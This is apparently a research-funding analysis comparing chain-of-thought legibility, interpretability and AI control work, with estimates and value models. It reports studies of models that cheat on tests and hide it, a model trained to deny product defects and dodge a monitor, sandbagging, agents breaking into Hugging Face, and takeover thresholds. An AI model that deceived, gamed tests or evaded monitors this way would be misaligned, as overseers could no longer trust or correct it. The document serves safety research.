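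The first was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, after it was trained to write shorter reasoning. Another model rated each chain from 0 to 4 for how much of the necessary reasoning it contained and how easy it was to follow, and the researchers combined the two ratings. On hard science questions, this training had lowered the average combined rating from 3.79 to 3.48. The new method recovered 56% of that loss and gave up only a fifth of the token savings. On competition maths, it recovered 24% of the loss. The GPT-OSS-120B result is the least impressive of the three, because the loss was small and simply rewarding longer reasoning was competitive with the new method.

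The second was a coding model with 7 billion parameters that had learned to pass the visible tests by cheating and to keep quiet about it:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Programs that really work | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Honest programs that it wrongly flags | 2.9% | 3.9% |

In Guan and colleagues' study, the g-mean² score rises from about 0.01 to 0.36, which is better than random guessing, but the monitor still misses more than 60% of the remaining cheating. The larger gain is that the model cheats much less. Out of 1,000 programs, the number that cheat undetected falls from about 850 to about 170. Rewarding longer reasoning did little here, and the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating.

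For the third test, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B on invented documents that taught it to hide product defects from customers. The documents also described a monitor that would punish the model for mentioning this in its reasoning. When a product was defective, the model denied it 55.6% of the time, and the monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. After the new training, the model denied the defect 24.5% of the time, and the monitor caught 93.1% of those denials.

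None of this reduced accuracy much. The shortened model did at least as well as before on two standard benchmarks, and the coding model wrote far more working programs. The penalty on changed outputs seems to matter for this, because without it only 20.7% of the coding model's programs worked and the monitor's false alarm rate rose to 20.1%. The main drawback was longer reasoning in some tests, which takes more computing. The coding gain is a familiar kind of capability spillover, but much of it only repaired damage the researchers had done themselves, so it is weak evidence of what the method would add to a normal commercial model.

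The gains were smaller on undamaged models. The training made it easier for a monitor to predict from partial reasoning whether a 7-billion-parameter model would give an unsafe answer. On one safety benchmark, the monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe cases) rose from 63.8% to 74.6%. Anwar and colleagues also report that more chains of thought contained a step that changed the final answer, but the increase on science questions, from 41.9% to at most 45.5%, is well within the margin of error.

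### What the new training method can't fix

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, showed that mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because the reasoning may predict the output in a way that the monitor fails to interpret. The reward also gives a model nothing extra for disclosing a harmful action if it takes the same action every time it sees a certain prompt, since all of its chains would predict that action equally well. The method helps most when the model sometimes behaves well and sometimes badly.

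Companies would also have to decide whether to relax a rule against optimising a model's reasoning directly. OpenAI has promised not to do this to its frontier models, and this method does it, although with a safer kind of reward than a monitor's verdict. Anwar and colleagues see the method as an extra training stage that would extend present practice. They found no meaningful rise in controllability on science questions after adjusting for the length of the reasoning, which is encouraging. But their largest model is far weaker than Astra, and they don't yet know whether the gains would survive further training or a model that actively tried to get round them. Estimating the reward would also take a lot of compute for agents that take hundreds of steps.

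The experts AISI interviewed were divided on training models to support oversight. According to Taylor's introduction to *Loss of Oversight* (2026), many think that with enough effort it could become a central safeguard as models have less need to write down their reasoning. Others doubt that honesty learned in training would carry over to real use. *Monitorability Is Trainable* is the best evidence so far for the first view, but it does not settle whether the honesty would carry over.

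### Avoidable losses and losses that come with capability

The causes differ in how much a developer would have to give up to avoid them:

| Cause | Effect | Cost of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Grading the reasoning for signs of misconduct | More silent hacking | Very low |
| Rewarding short reasoning | Less for a monitor to read | Higher running costs |
| Training on text from other models | Can raise controllability | Unknown, possibly high |
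| Recurrent depth | More steps between readable words | Some capability or efficiency |
| Better pre-training | More ability without a chain of thought | Most of the progress in base models |

Research can do most about the causes near the top. Finding an accidental penalty, or predicting that two rewards will conflict, costs little compared with a training run, and a company loses almost nothing by acting on the result. Recurrent depth is harder to address because a company that gives it up may fall behind competitors that keep it, and only a shared standard would remove that disadvantage.

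Nobody has a comparable remedy for the gains in no-CoT capability, the ability to solve problems without written reasoning, that come from better pre-training. A company could stop lowering perplexity, but it would give up much of what makes each new model better. Draganover's evidence suggests that even this might not be enough, because loops can raise no-CoT capability while perplexity stays the same. Training a model to write informative reasoning changes its usual behavior but doesn't remove its ability to work without writing. Potts and other critics therefore have good grounds for saying that safety plans should prepare for models that don't need to write out their reasoning.

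For a funder, how long reasoning stays readable mostly affects S, the safety gain. Suppose a project would produce 2 units of safety a year for five years, but models stop needing readable reasoning for dangerous work after two. The gain falls from 10 to 4. With a capability spillover of 0.5, the project still does more good than harm as long as k, the harm per unit of capability, is below 8. A training project with the same safety gain but a spillover of 8 would need k to be below 0.5, compared with 1.25 if the gain lasted all five years. A shorter future for readable reasoning therefore strengthens the case for cheap measurement over ambitious training, unless the training itself keeps reasoning readable for longer.

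OpenAI is now trying to find out whether it can reverse the rise in controllability in future models. If it succeeds without making them less capable, a good part of what happened with Astra was avoidable. Pachocki also hopes to combine the chain of thought with monitoring of the model's internals, so that less depends on the text alone.

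## Legibility, interpretability and control as uses of the next researcher or dollar

Monitoring a model's internals along with its chain of thought, as Pachocki hopes to do, would draw on legibility, interpretability and control research. These fields compete for many of the same people and funders. An extra researcher or dollar tends to achieve more in a less crowded field, because many of its good ideas are still untried.

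### How many people work in each field

Nobody has a reliable count of the researchers in each area. The most detailed estimates are in Arb Research's yearly survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. It estimates full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one. The estimates are 10 to 100 for chain-of-thought monitoring and 5 to 50 for control. The review splits interpretability into 14 topics, whose ranges add up to between about 380 and 930. The largest topic is reverse engineering (working out a model's internal algorithms piece by piece), at 100 to 200.

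The ranges are wide because the researchers spent only about two hours on each topic and used only public information. Adding up the interpretability topics also counts some people more than once. For example, "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" list the same leading names. The other two fields overlap as well, and one paper on whether models can disguise their reasoning appears in Arb's lists for both.

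*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives each organisation a single category. The interpretability organisations it lists have 122 people, the control organisations have 11, and Geodesic, the only chain-of-thought monitoring organisation, has 4. This method hides most legibility research, which happens inside organisations with other labels. The analysis puts all 15 people counted at OpenAI under "LLM safety" and all 40 at Anthropic under interpretability, although Anthropic also has a control team.

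McAleese estimates that about 600 people work in technical AI safety and that the number is growing by 21% a year. One reader noticed that McAleese had revised the figures for past years upwards, and inferred that the true total might be 1.5 to 2 times as large. A LessWrong post from July 2026, *i think alignment work is more promising than control work*, estimates that about 40 of the 750 people at established groups work on control. When independent researchers, fellows and students are included, the estimate is 100 of 1,500.

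Interpretability is clearly more crowded than chain-of-thought monitoring, but Arb's estimates don't show by how much. If every doubling of a field's staff brings the same amount of progress, the next person matters less in a larger field, in proportion to its size. For the next person to be equally useful in either field, doubling interpretability's staff would then have to be worth about 4 times as much as doubling chain-of-thought monitoring's, using Arb's lowest total for interpretability and highest for chain-of-thought monitoring, or 93 times as much using the opposite extremes. Control and chain-of-thought monitoring are both small, and either could be the smaller.

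### Where the money comes from

In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 areas of technical safety research. It starred its eight favourites, including tests of control methods, research on hidden meanings in chains of thought, and practical applications of interpretability. It listed training models to put more of their reasoning into words, but did not star it, and it set a high bar for proposals for more transparent architectures. The funder therefore gave higher priority to learning whether reasoning was becoming unreadable than to building models whose reasoning would stay readable.

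The request doesn't divide the money among the areas, but an even split would have given each about $1.9 million. Open Philanthropy warned that the list favoured areas its grant evaluators knew, so a star is weak evidence of an area's merit.

Companies seem to pay for most chain-of-thought monitoring research. Arb lists only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as its funders, whereas several interpretability topics also have charitable and academic funders. The British government supports work in more than one of these fields through AISI. AISI's Model Transparency team produced the May report on oversight and, according to the institute, a December 2025 study of ten methods for detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The institute's list of the team's work doesn't include a budget or headcount.

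Private investors have put far more into interpretability than this one philanthropic programme offered to all 21 areas. Goodfire, an interpretability company, raised $50 million in a round that included Anthropic (Goodfire, *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion (Goodfire, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*). OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while trying to understand the security breaches of summer 2026. OpenAI considered buying the company for at least four times its February valuation, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. A second article, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, describes the talks as being about either an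 acquisition or a partnership.

| Measure | Date | Legibility | Interpretability | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, by topic (Arb Research) | 2025 | 10–100 | About 380–930, with double counting | 5–50 |
| People, by organisation's main label (McAleese) | 2025 | 4 | 122 | 11 |
| People at established groups (LessWrong post) | July 2026 | No separate count | No separate count | About 40 |
| Papers and posts listed (Arb Research) | 2025 | 17 | 33 on reverse engineering, 44 on sparse coding | 22 |
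| Areas in the $40 million call (Open Philanthropy) | 2025 | 1 starred, 1 unstarred, 1 with a high bar | 2 starred, 4 unstarred | 1 starred |
| Investment in Goodfire | To February 2026 | No comparable figure | $200 million | No comparable figure |

The legibility column mainly covers chain-of-thought monitoring. None of these sources counts the people who make reasoning readable for users or analyse traces to improve products, and those people may outnumber the people the column does cover.

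### What experts would fund

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists to rate areas of AI reliability and security research from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. Importance meant that solving the area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing more than $10 billion of damage. Tractability meant that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Each area's score, out of 25, was the product of its two average ratings.

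Oversight and monitoring of AI agents came fourth, with a score of 19.7 (4.67 × 4.22). That area includes both reading an agent's reasoning and watching its actions, so the result favours legibility and control together but doesn't rank one above the other. The experts rated some work on understanding models' internals as very important but did not expect $10 million to achieve much there. O'Brien and colleagues think this work needs larger programmes lasting several years.

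The survey deserves only modest weight. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 people, and 53 took part. Many had written leading papers in the areas on the list, so some were probably rating their own specialities. The top area, how new abilities emerge as models grow, scored 21.25, but only three people rated its importance. If one of them had answered 4 instead of 5, it would have scored 19.8, about the same as agent monitoring. The experts answered by early March 2025, before the position paper on monitorability and long before Astra.

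Mark Xu's *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* proposes moving people between alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people want, and control research until one more researcher in either field would reduce the chance of disaster equally. Xu guessed that the right split among the post's readers was close to half and half.

The July 2026 post recommends about eight alignment researchers for every control researcher. Its author judges control research to be about a quarter as useful as alignment research, and expects its good ideas to run out about twice as fast. The extra alignment researchers would come from other fields, such as interpretability. Commenters who also favoured alignment suggested ratios of between two and four to one. These people know the field well, but their ratios differ widely, mainly because they disagree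 about how long control will work.

### Interpretability's turn to practical goals

Many interpretability researchers once hoped to explain a model's computations fully enough to certify it as safe. Their most popular tool was the sparse autoencoder, but by March 2025 enthusiasm for it was waning. In *White-box Methods for AI Control*, Nanda (2025) discussed findings that cast doubt on its practical value and described a shift from seeking perfect understanding to solving particular problems. After sparse autoencoders performed poorly on practical tasks, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave them a lower priority.

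*Pragmatic interpretability*, an entry on the website of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety (2025), describes the newer approach. Researchers pick a safety problem, such as a model with a hidden goal, and try simple tools on it, such as training a probe to detect the goal or altering the model's activations to change its behaviour. They measure progress by results on a task that stands in for the real problem, and no longer wait to understand the model completely.

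Stated priorities changed more than the work itself did. Arb estimates that 30 to 60 people worked on pragmatic interpretability in 2025, compared with 50 to 100 on sparse coding, which includes sparse autoencoders. It lists only three publications on pragmatic interpretability and 44 on sparse coding. However, some of those 44 report problems with the method, and a year's publications partly reflect decisions made the year before.

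Interpretability research's turn toward practical tasks makes it easier to compare with legibility research. For example, researchers can test a probe meant to catch cheating against a monitor that reads the chain of thought. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2025 that interpretability methods had seldom beaten methods that don't use a model's internals. Probes have since outperformed such methods in some comparisons, including in work by Ivanova and colleagues, though these researchers chose their tasks because reading the text worked badly on them.

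### Present use and access

Legibility has the strongest record of use so far. Baker (2025) reported in *The Importance and Fragility of CoT Monitorability* that monitoring chains of thought could be highly effective at catching misbehaviour during the training and deployment of OpenAI's most advanced models. In May 2026 Taylor and colleagues at AISI still considered the chain of thought the most informative signal available to monitors, and some of the most persuasive evidence for getting decision-makers to act. An official can read a sentence in which an agent plans to cheat, but would need an expert to explain a probe's score.

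Interpretability has a shorter record. Taylor and colleagues found that companies were beginning to use linear probes, the simplest internal monitors, in products, but that more advanced methods remained experimental. Control research has influenced the systems that companies use to monitor their own agents. Those systems also read chains of thought and sometimes use probes, so it would be arbitrary to credit one field with any incident they prevent.

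The three fields differ more clearly in the access they require. Interpretability researchers need a model's weights or activations, so outsiders work mostly on open-weight models. Outsiders can also study legibility on these models, which provide raw reasoning, but the most important legibility questions are about closed frontier models, whose raw traces companies usually hide. Control researchers can build and test monitors with ordinary commercial access, which Open Philanthropy's grants can cover, but they can't know whether a safeguard will work inside a company without trying it on the company's own systems. One commenter on the July post saw this as a strength of control, because a company can run the decisive tests in the setting it cares about if researchers have prepared them in advance.

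### Spillovers and commercial money

Goodfire's products show how interpretability can make AI more capable. The company says it used interpretability to guide reinforcement learning and cut a language model's hallucinations by half. It also wants to show developers what a model is learning during training and let them correct it. If that works, the capability gains could be much larger than those from legibility research, apart from the gains that came with written reasoning itself. Goodfire also found possible new markers of Alzheimer's disease inside a biological model, a benefit that has little to do with AI safety.

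Control research barely changes the model, so its direct spillover is small. Its indirect spillover could be large, because one of its aims is to let people use AI systems they can't trust. Xu's definition of control includes getting economically productive work out of such systems, especially more safety research. A successful control method therefore widens deployment, as good chain-of-thought monitoring would. The effect on safety depends on whether companies use these systems for safety research or for ordinary work.

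Goodfire's investors will probably pay for interpretability tools that debug and improve models, so a charity's money would add little there. They have less reason to pay for a slow project to find deception in a model that performs well. Commercial incentives divide legibility research and control in much the same way. For control, a company will pay to stop an agent deleting its code, but may be less willing to pay for safeguards against a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

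### How long each field stays useful

The July post illustrates how long control stays useful with an invented scale of AI capability. Suppose an AI system needs 200 points to take over the world without control, and 225 with basic safeguards. Control makes the difference only for systems between 200 and 225 points, and each further improvement has to restrain a more capable system. According to the post, alignment methods should keep working for longer, because they shape a model during training instead of trying to outwit the finished one.

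Commenters replied that control becomes useful long before 200 points. A system too weak to take over could still sabotage research meant to make its successors safe, and catching it might determine how dangerous those successors are. The recent break-in at Hugging Face supports this reply, since the agents responsible did real damage without being close to taking over the world. But the reply does not show that control helps at the upper end of the scale. *The Case Against AI Control Research* questions whether lessons from restraining early systems will carry over to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

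Interpretability might last longer, because a model can't avoid having internal states. The July post's author doubts this, expecting capable models to use introspection to dodge probes. A commenter replied that if developers don't train a model against their internal monitors, the monitors only have to withstand the model's own attempts to evade them, and not training pressure, which the commenter considered the greater threat. The same is true of chains of thought, but they have an extra weakness because a model can need less written reasoning, as Astra does, without trying to evade anyone.

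### How the fields depend on one another

A monitor that reads chains of thought is often the trigger for other safeguards. Korbak and colleagues describe a system that flags suspicious reasoning so that software can block the action, replace it with a safer one or send it for closer review. If the reasoning becomes unreadable, those later steps still work, but something else has to trigger them. Delaney and colleagues value chain-of-thought monitoring because it lets people intervene before a model carries out its plan. Some of the money spent on legibility therefore also pays for control.

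AISI divides what overseers can observe into four kinds of evidence: internal activations, chains of thought, external actions and messages between agents. If overseers lose one, they have to rely more on the others. Taylor and colleagues consider action monitoring a minimum but not enough alone, because many harmful actions look innocent without the reasoning behind them. They call internal methods a promising backstop, but as of May 2026 they did not think these methods were ready to make up for the loss of other evidence.

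Some legibility research would still be useful if models stopped writing out their reasoning, because agents also write messages to one another and store notes in text. The Hugging Face investigation relied heavily on such messages. Tools for searching thousands of traces could work on these messages and notes too. However, Taylor and colleagues warn that future systems might store memories in a form people can't read, or learn by changing their weights as they work, so these records could also disappear.

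Interpretability researchers also have a reason to want readable reasoning. To train a probe for cheating, they need examples of models known to have been cheating, which a chain of thought can provide. They could train the probe on agents that state their plans, then test it on agents that do not. This will be harder if few models state their plans, so work on fallbacks may be easier now than after they become necessary. AISI recommends preserving current evidence while preparing replacements.

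### The value of making readability last

A simple model shows how preserving readable reasoning compares with making better use of it. The numbers are invented and only illustrate the argument. Suppose readable reasoning brings a safety benefit b this year, and each year it has a probability q of surviving into the next. The expected benefit is b this year, qb next year, q²b the year after that, and so on:

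b + qb + q²b + … = b ÷ (1 − q)

Raising q from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the total by two-thirds, from 2b to about 3.3b. A better monitor that did not extend readability would have to increase the yearly benefit by two-thirds to do as much good. Work that keeps reasoning readable can therefore be worth more than work that uses it.

A single project will have a much smaller effect. If it raises q by one percentage point, it adds 0.02b when q starts at 0.3, 0.04b when it starts at 0.5, and 0.11b when it starts at 0.7. Preservation is therefore most valuable when readability already has a good chance of lasting, and achieves little when readable reasoning is about to disappear, because it only slightly improves the chance of one more year.

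A lower q strengthens the case for fallbacks. Over ten years, the model gives an average of 3.2 readable years and 6.8 unreadable ones at q = 0.7, 2.0 and 8.0 at q = 0.5, and 1.4 and 8.6 at q = 0.3. From the highest q to the lowest, the value of using readable reasoning falls by more than half, while the number of years that would need a fallback rises by about a quarter. The case for fallbacks is fairly strong at all three values, as long as the fallbacks work.

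The yearly benefit, b, is constant in this model. If monitoring becomes more important as agents grow more powerful, and b rises by 20% a year, the total becomes b ÷ (1 − 1.2q). That is 2.5b at q = 0.5 and 6.25b at q = 0.7, so making readability last becomes even more valuable. The model also treats reasoning as either readable or not, but Astra and AISI's tests suggest that readability will probably disappear first for short tasks and last longest for work that takes many steps. A funder should therefore use a lower q for a payment agent that can do harm with one command than for an agent that would need weeks to sabotage a research project.

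### Ranking the projects

The table applies the accounting rule, now including how long reasoning is expected to stay readable. It assumes that readable reasoning benefits everyone by a total of 100 a year, that every project costs the same, and that one unit of capability does as much harm as one unit of safety does good (k = 1). As before, C is the capability spillover, and p and r are the shares of the safety gain and the spillover, respectively, that others would have produced anyway. All the inputs are guesses informed by the evidence on each kind of project. The last two rows show interpretability and control over ten years for comparison.

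| Project | Safety gain | p | r | C | Value at q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving readable reasoning | Raises q by 0.01 | 0.3 | – | 0 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 8.0 |
| Measuring monitorability | 2 per readable year | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Training models to be monitorable | 3 per readable year | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Analysing traces | 2 per readable year | 0.8 | 0.9 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
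| Making reasoning readable for users | 0.5 per readable year | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Internal methods as a fallback | 0.6 per unreadable year | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Control | 0.6 per readable year, 0.3 per unreadable year | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

At q = 0.5, measuring one project, the safety gain is 2 × 2 = 4. Subtracting the 40% that others would have produced leaves 2.4, and subtracting the spillover of 0.06 gives a value of about 2.3. The other rows use the same calculation.

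With these guesses, preservation and measurement rank first and second if q, the chance that readability survives each year, is at least 0.5. Training to be monitorable is third among the legibility projects, and trace analysis and readability for users come last. At q = 0.3, internal methods overtake all the legibility projects. The value of control hardly changes with q, because control loses only part of its benefit when the reasoning becomes unreadable, so it is a sensible choice for a funder who has no idea how long readability will last.

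Modest changes to the guesses would reverse the small differences in the middle column. The gap between the top two legibility projects and the bottom two is more robust, because companies would pay for most of the work in the bottom two anyway.

### What would change the order

The value of preservation research depends most on whether companies act on it. If the same project raised q by only half a percentage point, its value at q = 0.5 would fall from 2.9 to 1.4, below the values for measurement, internal methods and control. If companies ignored the research, it would be worth nothing. A grant to study which architectures preserve readability is therefore a much better use of money when a company has agreed to consider the results or a shared standard is likely to incorporate them.

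Measurement would lose its place if others did most of the work. OpenAI has released its tests, and Europe requires some companies to report their results. If companies would have done 80% of a project anyway, the project's value would drop to 0.7. A funder can avoid much of this drop by supporting measurements that companies have little reason to make, such as comparisons between rival models or tests of whether scores predict real monitoring failures.

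The value of training depends on whether it also raises q and on the size of k. A method that also raised q by one percentage point would be worth about 3.1, slightly more than preservation. The method developed by Anwar and colleagues might do this if its gains survive later training, which they have not yet tested. Without the increase in q, training becomes harmful once k exceeds 1.5. Someone who thinks faster AI progress is twice as harmful as the table assumes would therefore oppose the training project but could still support measurement.

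Trace analysis ranks low here because companies already do most of it. An outside investigation of a serious incident would rank higher if others would have produced only 30% of the safety gain. The value of trace analysis would then rise from 0.4 to 2.4, about the same as measurement. The Hugging Face investigation was an example, though OpenAI had to open its records before anyone could do it.

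Internal methods have the widest range of plausible values. If they worked twice as well as the table assumes, they would be worth 4.2 at q = 0.5, more than any of the legibility projects. If investors and companies would have paid for 80% of the safety gain anyway, internal methods would be worth only 0.4. Goodfire's funding and OpenAI's interest in buying the company make the lower value more likely for tools with commercial uses. Charitable money probably has more effect when it funds tests of whether internal methods can catch a model that hides its plans.

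A researcher who joins an AI company can study raw traces from its newest models and argue for preserving them when the company chooses an architecture or training method. A charity usually can't buy that access, so its money is better suited to public tests, research on open-weight models and independent investigators who are ready to start when a company does grant access.
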